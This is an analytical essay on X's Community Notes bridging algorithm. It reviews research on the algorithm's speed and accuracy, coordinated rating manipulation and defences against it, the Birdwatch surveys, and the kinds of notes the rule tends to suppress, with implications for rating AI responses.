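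The new model's main benefit is speed. It needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy that the original reached with 20 to 160. To test this, the researchers retrained both models every two days through October 2024 and used them to score new notes from small random samples of each note's ratings. The test covered only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings.

Accuracy in this test means how close a model's score for a note was to the score the same model gave later, when most of the note's ratings had arrived. A model that quickly settled on a wrong score would therefore still do well, as Goyal and colleagues point out, so they also ran simulations with known true scores. When 30% of the simulated raters ignored quality, the new model's error was 0.143, compared with 0.194 for the original. This is encouraging, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the new model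 about how raters differ.

Real data has no independent measure of quality, so "quality" can only mean what raters agree on after the model has subtracted viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues argue that this differs from conformity, because the viewpoint term absorbs political dissent and an expert who spots a flaw that others miss will gain weight once later raters recognize it. That argument works when there is a fact for later raters to discover. On a contested label, someone may dissent for reasons that the main axis doesn't capture, such as religious belief in a pool that divides mainly over party politics. No new fact will show that person to be right, so their weight may stay low. When the researchers added a second viewpoint factor, the method still needed 24–27% fewer ratings, but this doesn't show how the model treats such dissenters.

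### Staged agreement

All these methods infer an account's viewpoint from its past ratings, which may not reflect what its owner believes. A coordinated group can therefore fake agreement between accounts that appear to hold opposing views. Selvam and colleagues simulated such an attack on the factorization alone, using real notes. They found that up to 10.7% of recent notes with below-median scores could be pushed over the Helpful threshold with fewer than ten added ratings.

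The 10.7% figure assumes the accounts can take positions across the full range of viewpoints. With the narrower range the researchers achieved in their simulation, it falls to 7.0%. Among all notes below the Helpful threshold, including those just short of it, the share was 27–32%. No note below the Not Helpful limit could be promoted with fewer than ten ratings. The calculation leaves out X's other safeguards and the ratings that ordinary contributors would add once the note appeared, both of which make manipulation harder. But the search was approximate, so some notes may need fewer ratings than the researchers found.

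Staging agreement may even involve a "not helpful" rating, since the earlier example of ten clustered raters showed that a rejection can tilt the fitted line and raise its height at zero. The formula for the score shows when a rejection leaves the note with a higher score than an approval would:

x × x̄ > mean of x² + 0.03

Here x is the new rater's viewpoint, and the averages include that rater. In that example, the left side is 0.55 and the right side is 0.35. When the two camps balance, x̄ is close to zero and the problem doesn't arise. Anyone who runs the rule can check this condition for each item.

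### What the defences cost

X's defences against coordination delay notes or discard ratings. The simplest requires a minimum of four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of zero. This stops notes that only one camp likes, but it also delays good notes on subjects that one camp rarely rates. It does little against staged agreement, which produces approvals on both sides.

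X also looks for groups of accounts whose ratings are suspiciously correlated. The program can discard their ratings, or refit the model without them to see whether a note's score changes much. The more notes a group targets together, the easier it is to detect. But honest people who follow the same accounts also see and rate the same notes, so the program may discard genuine ratings. A related check recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the note then scores too low, it has to wait for more ratings. This limits the influence of a few very active accounts, but some of them belong to the program's most committed volunteers.

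Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, added a population-sample check in response to their findings. Contributors rate some notes they come across while using the app, and others because X asks them to, through a notification or a feed called "Needs Your Help". The check recalculates a note's score using only the ratings X asked for. If this score differs by more than a set margin from the main score, which is based on all ratings, the note can't become Helpful. Contributors can still rate any note without being asked, and those ratings count towards the main score.

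This works because a group can't choose which of its accounts X will ask. If X asks a random 1% of contributors about each note, the group needs about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample. But the second score rests on fewer ratings, so a good note can fail the check by chance. The check also applies only to notes that are about to become Helpful, so it doesn't protect a note from people who organize to vote it down.

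Selvam and colleagues see drawbacks in several other defences. Stricter identity checks would exclude legitimate contributors, and a higher threshold would delay good notes. Adding viewpoint factors might lead the model to bridge differences in writing style or humour. If X stopped publishing its code and ratings, raters' viewpoints would be harder to reconstruct, but outsiders could no longer check the system.

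### Voting notes down

CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) documents organized attempts to remove notes. After the Telegram appeal described earlier, a note lost its Helpful status. The channel's subscribers may not have caused this, because any note attracts more ratings once the public can see it. Reporters found at least twenty other appeals from the same channel, Shadow of Ezra, and another called The General, all about notes on the channels' own X posts.

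A successful campaign to vote a note down wouldn't need many people. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a note with 80% approval from 100 raters in two equal camps scores 0.52. Thirty more rejections, all from one camp, would lower the score below 0.39, and the note would disappear. If the rejections came equally from both camps, 24 would be enough. The bridging rule therefore gives only slight protection against one camp voting a note down.

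Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied larger attacks in simulations where they knew each note's true quality. They used the equation that the program fits to simulate about 10,750 raters judging 20,000 notes, with a realistic pattern of missing ratings. Even when all the raters were honest, the program left more than 40% of the good notes unpublished in most conditions. Sparse data seems to be the main reason, because the program missed only 1.3% of the good notes in a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes.

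The researchers then added raters who voted down every good note. When these raters made up less than about 10% of the pool, the 66% filter removed most of them. At about 12%, there were enough of them to change the provisional verdicts that the filter checks raters against, so their ratings started to match and the filter no longer caught them. The program then published none of the good notes.

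Attackers who targeted only one side's notes needed to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of that side's good notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. Polarization and honest raters' tendency to choose notes by side both made this easier. In the worst combination of these two conditions, Truong and colleagues found that about 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

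These percentages refer to attacks on the whole system. The data behind the simulations included 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be about 138,000 people. A group targeting a single note only has to outweigh its other raters. Goyal and colleagues tested smaller attacks by adding ratings to the real data from 2024. Groups of 10 to 80 raters from one camp each voted down a similar number of good notes from the other camp. Compared with the original model, their weighted model reduced the damage to the notes' scores by 8% for groups of ten and by 29–39% for larger groups, so most of the damage remained.

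### What changes with a recruited panel

Many of these problems arise because volunteers choose whether to join and what to rate. A developer who recruits a panel and assigns AI responses to its members removes both choices. Suppose the panel has 1,000 members and the developer picks 20 at random for each response. If ten members conspire to promote a response, there is an 82% chance that none of them will be asked to rate it, and less than a 2% chance that two or more will. An appeal on Telegram would achieve little, because outsiders can't rate. The population-sample check becomes unnecessary, since the developer has requested every rating. Members can't seek out items from their own side, and the developer can ensure that enough people from each camp rate every item.

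Members have little reason to guess the verdict if they can't see each other's ratings and their pay doesn't depend on agreement. Dismissing people who often disagree with the verdict, as the 66% filter does, gives members a reason to conform. The filter would also be expensive, because a developer who lost half the ratings, as the pilot did, would already have paid for them. Questions with clear factual answers are a better way to find careless raters.

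Assigning items to raters doesn't help with dissent that the main axis fails to capture, which can still look like insensitivity to quality. It also requires a panel. A developer who relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from a product's users is running an open system like X's, with the same risks of self-selection and coordinated voting.

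## Testing the rule against a plain vote

The defences against coordination are worthwhile only if bridging gives better verdicts than a plain vote. The most direct evidence comes from surveys Twitter ran while choosing a rule for Birdwatch.

### The Birdwatch surveys

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed random samples of Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors. A control group saw a potentially misleading tweet on its own, and a treatment group saw the same tweet with its note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with a statement summarizing the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet and the note and rated how helpful the note was. The survey therefore measured a note's effect on people's beliefs separately from how helpful they found it.

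After a pilot, the second wave went to 7,387 people in December 2021 and covered 38 notes. The candidates were recent notes that scored well under at least one of several rules, including the old 84% vote and some versions of matrix factorization.

| | Notes chosen by the 84% vote | Notes chosen by matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in agreement with the tweet | 22% | 41% |
| Democrats who found the notes helpful | 71% | 75% |
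| Independents who found the notes helpful | 41% | 51% |
| Republicans who found the notes helpful | 35% | 47% |

Wojcik and colleagues report a gain in helpfulness over their baselines of about 3 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Compared with the vote alone, the gains in their table are 4 and 12 points. The Republican figures have margins of error of about 6 and 12 points, so their ranges overlap.

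The vote was less strict than bridging, which makes their results of 22% and 41% harder to compare. Of the 4,512 responses behind the belief results, 4,027 concerned notes that the vote had chosen, and 1,081 concerned notes that matrix factorization had chosen. If each note received a similar number of responses, the vote chose about 34 of the 38 notes and matrix factorization about nine, with at least five chosen by both. This would explain why the vote's 22% matched the result for all the notes together. A stricter vote that also picked only nine notes might have closed some of the gap, but the survey didn't include one.

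The two sets of notes also belonged to different sets of tweets. In the unweighted results, 32% of the control group agreed with the tweets in the bridging rule's set, compared with 23% for those in the vote's set. Among people who saw the notes, agreement was about 21% and 20%, respectively. The bridging rule's notes had a larger effect because more people initially believed the tweets. Those notes may have been more persuasive, or the beliefs may have been easier to change. Separating these explanations would require comparing rival notes on the same tweet.

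The surveys also asked whether people agreed with the note's own claim, and those answers fit the case for bridging better. The notes chosen by the vote raised agreement among Democrats and independents but not among Republicans. The notes chosen by matrix factorization raised the odds of agreement among Republicans by about 60%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Wojcik and colleagues used the second wave to choose their rule from several candidates, so that wave probably overstates how well the rule works. The best performer among several rules tested on a few dozen notes is likely to have been lucky as well as good. The third wave, in April 2022, tested the chosen rule on 46 new notes with 15,935 people, and the reduction in agreement was 26%. Part of the decline from 41% may be due to a lower threshold, because notes qualified with a bridging score of 0.3 instead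 of the 0.40 required for display. This wave had no notes chosen by a vote, so it confirms that the rule finds useful notes but doesn't show that it finds better ones than a vote would.

In the third wave, the notes changed Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs by similar amounts, but about 78% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with 53% of independents and 48% of Republicans. Agreement between camps of contributors therefore did not produce majority approval among Republicans in general.

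The surveys can't show how often the rule selects false notes, because the researchers removed three notes with factual errors from each wave to avoid misinforming participants. The researchers also worked for Twitter, though they gave the analysis to a researcher who had not directly developed the algorithm.

### Why resharing is a separate question

Much of the other evidence compares posts with a note to posts without one, which shows whether notes work but not whether bridging chooses them better than a vote. In Twitter's randomized test in the summer of 2022, people who could see the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a note cut reposts by 45.7% after it appeared and by 11.4% over the post's whole life. The newest estimates,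 from *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), are 61.2% and 14.9%. The reductions over a post's whole life are much smaller because most notes appear after most of the spread has happened.

### What happened when the rule changed

Twitter replaced the vote with bridging on 28 February 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, fitted the bridging model to ratings of 8,805 notes from the months before and after the change. After the change, raters and notes were less sharply divided into two clusters on the viewpoint factor, but the average bridging score did not change significantly.

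The researchers also built a network of who had rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably. They measured its "alignment", which is high when contributors split cleanly into two groups that approve of their own members and reject the other group. Alignment fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative links rose from 32% to 39%. Contributors therefore became more critical of each other, but their criticism followed the division between the groups less closely. Both changes also appeared among the contributors who were active in both periods.

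It is hard to say how much of this the new rule caused. The number of raters also rose from 6,155 to 12,813, and the news changed. Restricting the analysis to established contributors deals with the growth in raters but not the change in news. Still, Twitter told contributors about the new rule in a banner on the rating page, so they had a reason to rate differently.

To find out whether the notes had improved, Bertani and colleagues drew 80 at random from each period and collected ten outside judgments of each. They scored each note as the percentage of evaluators who found it helpful minus the percentage who found it unhelpful. The average rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but with so few notes, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.155). They also sampled notes regardless of whether they had been rated Helpful, so the result compares what contributors wrote in the two periods,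 and most of those notes would never have appeared under either rule. Testing how well each rule selects notes would require sampling the ones it chose.

### Verdicts that reverse

A selection rule is also less useful if its decisions don't last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their Helpful status. Notes lost it more often when the post was about health or politics, or came from a verified account or one with many followers. They lost it less often when the post was about science or the economy. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors also lost it more often than notes on posts by right-leaning authors.

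The study then looked at who rated these notes in the four hours before and after they appeared. It used a separate factorization, with 200 factors instead of one, to measure how similar each rater's record was to the note writer's. About 27% of the ratings came from people with similar views to the writer, 8% from people with opposing views and the rest from people in between. Once a note appeared, ratings from the similar and in-between groups became more favourable, while ratings from opponents became less favourable. The split was widest for notes that later disappeared. Rerunning X's algorithm without the opponents' ratings raised the scores of those notes most.

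The paper concludes that partisan or strategic rating, more than poor quality, explains the reversals. The rerun is weak support for this, because a bridging score falls when opponents object, whether or not they have a good reason. Some of the notes may also have passed the threshold early by chance, in which case later ratings corrected a mistake. Better support is that opponents turned against notes that cited high-quality sources. This is hard to explain as quality control, although a note can cite a good source and still miss the point.

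The study didn't run a plain vote on the same notes, so we can't tell whether 30.2% is high for a rule of this kind. Its data suggest the two rules would behave differently. After display, upvotes minus downvotes rose more, on average, for notes that later disappeared than for notes that lasted. A rule based on that net count would have moved many of the notes that disappeared up while the bridging rule was taking them down.

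### Checks against experts and fact-checkers

Outside judgments of accuracy avoid using ratings to evaluate a rule based on ratings. In the best-known check, which covers COVID-19 vaccines, ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 97% of 205 randomly sampled notes were entirely accurate, 2% were partially accurate and 0.5% were inaccurate. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The accuracy rate is impressive, but it comes from one subject with a large body of settled evidence. The figures also don't include a rate for the notes that a plain vote would have chosen, which might have been just as high.

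*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a newer study, covers many subjects and gives more detail about which posts receive notes. It uses posts that users asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. Grok judged 19,042 of these posts true or false. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true.

Much of that difference arose before the bridging rule was applied. Contributors wrote notes calling the post misleading on 25.4% of the false posts and 10.0% of the true ones, a ratio of about 2.5. Among posts with such a note, 27.5% of the false ones and 15.5% of the true ones had a note displayed, a ratio of about 1.8. The contributors' choice of which posts to write notes on therefore added more to the difference than the selection of which notes to display.

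A vote would also have favoured notes on false posts, since 54.7% of the ratings on those notes were "helpful", compared with 47.8% for notes on true posts. These averages don't show how the ratings were spread across notes, which determines whether a vote would have matched the bridging rule. One could check by setting an approval threshold that displays as many notes as the bridging rule does and comparing the two ratios.

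Grok's verdicts are an imperfect measure of whether a post is true. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, they matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, but fact-checkers matched each other only 59.3% of the time. Even when Grok judged a post true, the note on it wasn't necessarily wrong. Of the displayed notes on such posts, 37.4% dealt with framing, missing context or minor details and did not dispute the main claim.

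Fact-checkers' verdicts are also an imperfect test of the selection rule because some notes cite fact-checks as their source. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) compares the ratings of notes with and without such sources. A note that repeats a fact-checker's conclusion will agree with that fact-checker whether or not the rule worked. Reviewers should therefore judge the claims without seeing the notes, and the analysis should report notes based on fact-checks separately.

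### How to run a fair comparison

The same test can be run on any set of labels, including judgments of AI responses. It should apply both rules to the same items and ratings, and select the same number of items with each. This removes the difference in strictness that complicates the Birdwatch result. For AI responses, the best test cases are prompts where the vote and the bridging rule select different responses. The developer can then randomly assign each reader to one of the two responses, so that the rules are compared on the same question and among readers with similar starting beliefs.

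Responses that both rules select add nothing to the comparison. If each rule selects 100 responses and 70 are on both lists, a 10-point advantage on the other 30 shrinks to 3 points across the full lists. It takes less work to test only the responses on which the rules differ, and then report how often they differ.

The people who evaluate the chosen items should not be the people whose ratings selected them, because a rule can look good simply by fitting its own data. Before fitting either rule, the developer can set aside some raters from each camp, using their ratings of other items to assign them to camps. These raters' approval of the chosen items, reported separately for each camp, shows whether the agreement extends to new people. Bridging is designed to find cross-camp approval, though, so the test also needs an outcome that isn't a rating.

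The Birdwatch surveys show that the measured effect of notes can depend on the question asked. In the third wave, notes clearly reduced agreement with a tweet's claim but had no detectable effect on how accurate people said the tweet was. Wojcik and colleagues suggest that some people accept a correction but still call the tweet accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth.

For a response about immigration, a suitable outcome might be how well readers from each camp answer factual questions afterwards, or how fairly they describe the view they reject. For a refusal, it might be whether people with a legitimate task completed it elsewhere in the conversation, along with an expert's check for dangerous detail. Some contested labels have no such outcome because the disagreement is entirely about values. For those labels, the test can show that one rule's choices are more widely acceptable,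 but not that they are more correct.

The number of items matters as much as the number of readers. Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% on a yes-or-no outcome takes about 1,100 readers per rule, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success. That assumes independent answers, but people who read the same response tend to answer alike. With n readers, m of them per response, and a correlation ρ between answers about the same response, the effective number of readers is

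n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.05, 1,100 readers spread over ten responses provide only about as much information as 170 independent readers. Spread over 220 responses, with five readers each, they provide about as much as 920. For the same reason, nine notes are weak evidence for the 41% in the second Birdwatch wave, however many people read them.

The developer should also decide in advance how many ratings to collect for each item before applying the two rules, then collect more and count how many decisions change under each rule. Applying both rules to old ratings is an easy way to start, but it assumes that people would have rated the same way under either rule. If raters will know which rule is in use, a full test requires randomly assigning them to separate pools, telling each pool how its ratings will count, and comparing the items that the two pools select.

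## What the rule filters out and what it favours

Bridging may systematically leave out some kinds of notes even if it beats a plain vote on average. Several years of public data from X show which notes tend to appear. This evidence concerns only notes, so its implications for labels on AI responses are inferences.

### Most notes never get a verdict

In the January 2025 data, only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes had Helpful status, and 88.1% were still undecided. But Selvam and colleagues found that 59.7% of all individual ratings were "helpful".

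Readers of a post can't tell an undecided note from a rejected one, because neither appears. The absence of a note may also mislead them. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites work by Pennycook and colleagues showing that warnings on some false headlines make the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If notes have the same effect, a false post without a note seems somewhat more credible because X displays notes on other posts.

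Notes stay undecided because too few people rate them or because the raters disagree. In data from June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 10.85% of notes with at least five ratings. A third of these notes had fewer than 20 ratings. Among notes with at least 50, the published share was still only 18.3%, and part of that increase arises because published notes attract more ratings.

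A developer who recruits a panel can assign enough raters to every response, so the undecided share would probably be well below 88%, but responses that divide the panel would still be undecided. Leaving them out of the training data probably isn't neutral. When a note on X is undecided, the post appears without it, but a language model still has to answer when a user asks about abortion, and the reward model still scores the answer. Without labels on such prompts, the reward model would extrapolate from less contested ones, where it may have learned mainly that raters like long answers.

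### True statements that divide the camps

The equation has no term for accuracy, so a true note and a false one with the same ratings get the same score. With two equal camps and the baseline of 0.2 from the earlier worked example, the bridging score is (approval share − 0.2) / 1.15. If 90% of one camp and 30% of the other approve an accurate note, it scores 0.35 and stays hidden. If 70% of each camp approve a note, it scores 0.43 and appears.

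One would therefore expect fewer notes to appear on politically sensitive subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted about a fifth of the notes by subject, using mostly English keywords, and found large differences:

| Subject | Share of notes published | Average distance from zero on the political axis |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
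| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

These rates don't prove that the rule withholds accurate notes, because the notes may be slanted. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2% of notes fell on their author's side of the political axis, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Notes on immigration may do badly partly because many of them argue for one side.

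Posts for which contributors had already written accurate notes are better evidence of what the rule filters out. In June 2026, a false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes to debunk it, but none was shown publicly. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, attributes this to raters failing to agree on verifiable facts. Dividing the ratings among fifty competing notes may also have left each note with too few.

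The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, looked for the same problem before the 2024 presidential election. It examined 283 misleading posts and found that X did not show accurate notes on 209 of them, or 74% (Fortune, 2024). The group blamed the consensus requirement. It is one of X's most vocal critics, and it judged for itself which posts were misleading and which notes were accurate.

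The most recent count comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites. In October 2026 it reported that 93.1% of the posts in its sample of false claims about the US midterm elections had no note. NewsGuard selected posts that advanced claims it had identified as false, such as that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Only 13 of the posts had notes, according to the Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, which implies a sample of about 188. Elon Musk had advanced at least four false claims, and none of them carried a note. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), the posts covered 27 viral claims, and none of the posts spreading 23 of those claims had notes.

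The sample therefore represents known falsehoods, not political posts in general or notes awaiting a verdict. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that AFP gave no sample size, dates or method. The percentage also covers the whole process, so some posts may have had no note because nobody wrote one, and others because raters had not yet reached a verdict. In Wack and Warren's study of posts on many subjects, X displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false, almost exactly NewsGuard's 6.9%. The samples differ, but the match suggests that low coverage is a general problem and that NewsGuard's figure alone is weak evidence about political division.

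Europe had a similar gap. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* covers 894 posts that fact-checkers from 22 countries had identified as misinformation around the 2024 European Parliament elections. Of these, 11.7% carried a note or another warning label, 19.5% were no longer on X, and 68.8% showed no visible action.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, come closer to isolating the rule's effect. They analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings and compared the viewpoint factor with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. The factor aligned with the left-right divide, and the system systematically under-corrected polarizing posts around recent elections. The more accurately the factor captures a country's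 political division, the more reliably the rule withholds notes that divide people along it, so better measurement of viewpoints would not solve the under-correction.

Defenders of the rule reply that a note one side distrusts wouldn't persuade that side anyway. The Birdwatch surveys give this some support, since notes chosen by a vote raised agreement with their claims among Democrats and independents but not among Republicans. Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job* (2024) reports that Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes at X, answered the 2024 criticism by saying that notes are effective because of their quality. ISD, a disinformation research group, found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes, but concluded that the features behind this trust limit the system on polarizing subjects.

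The reply is strongest for readers who already believe the false claim. But a note also reaches people with no firm opinion, and it can reduce resharing without changing a partisan's mind. On the other hand, showing many one-sided notes might weaken the trust in the program that its other notes depend on. Nobody can settle this from X's ordinary data, because X never shows these notes. X would have to show some of them at random and measure the effects on both camps.

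Under a bridging rule, an AI answer that plainly states a fact one camp rejects could score lower than one that avoids the point. The argument about persuasion doesn't apply well here, because I expect that leaving out the fact the user asked for would not make an answer more persuasive.

 A developer who cares about factual accuracy would need to check it separately from approval.

### Disagreements that the axis doesn't capture

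People also disagree in ways that have little to do with left and right. Two voters for the same party may differ over whether to trust health agencies, mainstream news outlets or official statistics. If both approve a note, they have bridged that disagreement, but the model doesn't count this as bridging when their viewpoint factors are the same.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one viewpoint axis is enough by refitting X's basic equation with two viewpoint numbers for each rater and each note. The viewpoint term becomes the sum of two products, one for each axis, and the penalties stay the same. Their main dataset had 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters.

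Extra parameters always help a model fit the data it was fitted to, so the researchers held back 2% of the ratings and tried to predict them. They ran the full comparison on a smaller release from July 2026. The typical error fell from 0.377 with no viewpoint term to 0.309 with one axis and 0.290 with two. A third axis reduced the error by less than 0.001 further. When the researchers shuffled the ratings, extra axes did not improve the predictions.

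They then checked whether the second axis describes raters' views or just the subjects of notes. They fitted the model without any notes on COVID or Ukraine and held each rater's position on both axes fixed. They used half the ratings on each excluded subject to place its notes, then predicted the other half. The second axis cut the prediction error from 0.335 to 0.271 for COVID and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine. For both subjects it helped more than the first axis. People's ratings of notes on unrelated subjects therefore carry information about their views on COVID that a single axis misses.

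The researchers interpret the second axis as trust in institutions. Notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest along it, while those on immigration and cryptocurrency lie close to zero. They also cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that X's single factor partly tracks criticism of elites. But nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions, and the second axis in the COVID and Ukraine test correlated only weakly (0.26) with the second axis in the main fit. So although the test is good evidence of a second kind of disagreement, it is much weaker evidence that this disagreement is about trust in institutions.

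To see how the second axis relates to publication, Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided raters least politically. They sorted these into five groups by distance from zero on the second axis and compared the two extremes:

| Minimum ratings per note | Published, nearest zero on the second axis | Published, furthest from zero |
|---|---|---|
| No extra minimum | 45.8% | 2.7% |
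| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

Notes far from zero get fewer ratings, which explains part of the gap in the first row. Requiring at least 100 ratings reduces the ratio from 17 to about 6, but a large gap remains among notes with many ratings and little political division.

The researchers acknowledge that some of these notes may simply be less helpful. Their bridging scores are lower whether the model has one axis or two, so adding a second axis under the current rule wouldn't get them published. It would, however, show who supports them. With one axis, a note that people at one end of the second axis strongly support looks like a note with weak appeal in general.

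On any disagreement unrelated to the fitted axis, bridging amounts to a vote with a 66% threshold. In the worked example, suppose everyone who trusts institutions approves a note, everyone else rejects it, and both political camps contain the same mix of the two groups. The fitted line is then flat, and its height depends only on the share of raters who approve. If 60% of raters trust institutions, the note scores 0.35 and stays hidden. If 70% do, it scores 0.43 and is shown, even though everyone in the other group rejected it.

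There is still a reasonable case for using one axis. X uses one to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow, according to its documentation. Wojcik and colleagues found little benefit from a second axis in the much smaller pilot. Adding one would also require deciding what counts as bridging. Requiring agreement on both axes would result in even fewer published notes, while accepting agreement on either would let through notes that divide people politically. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, positions form two clusters on the political axis but a continuous spread on the second, so splitting raters at zero on the second axis would be somewhat arbitrary.

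With AI responses, the main axis of disagreement among raters might be length instead of politics. The rule would then reward agreement between people who like long answers and people who like short ones, and political disagreements would be decided by a 66% vote. A developer can check whether the rule is missing disagreements like these by testing whether a second axis improves predictions of held-out ratings.

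### Small groups

A harm that only a small group notices can go undetected in the same way. Suppose 100 people in two equal camps rate a response containing a joke about a disability. Six of them have the disability and object, and the other 94 approve. The response scores 0.64, compared with 0.70 if everyone had approved. The score is the same whether the six are all in one camp or split evenly between the two. Under these assumptions, 35 people would have to object before the score fell below 0.40.

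If the same six people instead make up the entire smaller camp, with the other 94 at the opposite end of the axis, the approval share is still 94% but the score is only 0.22. Bridging protects a minority whose members are at one end of the fitted axis, but it gives other minorities about as much protection as a plain vote.

A small group is unlikely to determine the axis, because the program fits the one that most reduces the total error. A response that splits raters 50 to 50 has a variance of 0.25 per rating, compared with 0.056 for one that splits them 94 to 6. The small group would therefore have to object to more than four times as many responses to affect the fit as much. X's 66% filter could reduce the group's influence further, because the program would discard all of a person's ratings if more than 34% of their counted ratings were objections to responses that passed.

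This is an inference from the equation, since the studies of X did not measure harms to minorities. It matters more for AI responses than for factual corrections, because a rater's own experience may be the only evidence that a response is demeaning or unsafe for people like them. An average over all raters won't reveal that, so the developer would have to examine the group's ratings separately.

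Small language communities have a different problem, which is a shortage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script, with a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X had published 7.76% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek share rose to 11.68%, which is not clearly different from the overall rate, so the shortfall came mainly from the lack of raters.

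Other languages mostly fit this explanation. Notes in Korean and Arabic also had few ratings, but X published them at above-average rates even before the adjustment. Hindi was the exception among the ten language groups, with a publication rate of 8.39% before the adjustment and 9.29% after it. The researchers identified languages by script and accent marks, so the figures for languages in the Latin alphabet are rough. Most Spanish notes, for example, ended up in the Portuguese group.

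Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting more raters in these languages rather than lowering the threshold, because coordinated voting is easiest to organize in a small community. For AI responses, a developer could set a minimum number of raters per item in each language. Fitting one model to all languages would provide more data, but the main axis would probably reflect disagreements among speakers of the largest languages.

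Very active raters are a small group, but they have a large influence on where the axis lies because they supply so many of the ratings. On X, the top 1% supplied 23.1% of the ratings and the top 10% supplied 61.5%. A panel with equal workloads avoids this problem, but a system that relies on users' thumbs-up clicks would probably have it.

### Sources, neutral wording and blandness

Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), whose results Andreou and Sirivianos summarize, found that the odds of a "helpful" judgment were 2.33 times as high for notes that linked to an external source. For example, if 50% of ratings on notes without a link were "helpful", the share for notes with one would be 70%. Links to highly biased sources, left or right, made a note less likely to be judged helpful.

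These results concern ratings, which come before the bridging rule, so a plain vote would favour sourced notes too. Bridging probably strengthens the preference for unbiased sources, because raters in the other camp can reject a note for citing a partisan source. The link may not fully explain why sourced notes rate better, since claims with a clear public record are easier both to source and to correct.

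The evidence that narrow, easily checked statements do better is less direct. Poynter (2024) found that, in a sample of posts from the 2024 US election, those with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and fairly uncontroversial. Many other checkable claims had no notes. Andreou and Sirivianos compared the words in published notes near the centre of the political axis with those in notes far from it. "Scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop" were typical of notes near the centre, which suggests that the subject matters most. They did not test wording or tone, so it is unclear whether neutral phrasing helps a note on the same subject.

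A neutral, well-sourced answer can still be informative, but the rule could favour bland answers, which say so little that neither camp has much to reject. An answer that 70% of each camp approve scores 0.43, while a more substantial one that 95% of one camp and 35% of the other approve scores 0.39 and misses the threshold.

The rating scale provides some protection against lukewarm notes scoring well. If every rater calls a note "somewhat helpful", each rating counts as 0.5 and the note scores only 0.26. With a thumbs-up button, the same raters might all click approve, and the note would score 0.70. A developer who offers only two options therefore can't distinguish a response that people like from one they merely tolerate.

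None of these studies measured blandness in notes directly. The Birdwatch surveys suggest that bridging doesn't select only bland notes, since the notes it chose reduced agreement with misleading tweets, which empty notes would be unlikely to do. The evidence from Meta's version of the system is less encouraging. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 published notes from the month before the midterms, about a quarter of them on US politics. Many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. Meta doesn't publish the notes that failed, so it is impossible to tell whether its rule favoured such notes or contributors wrote a lot of them.

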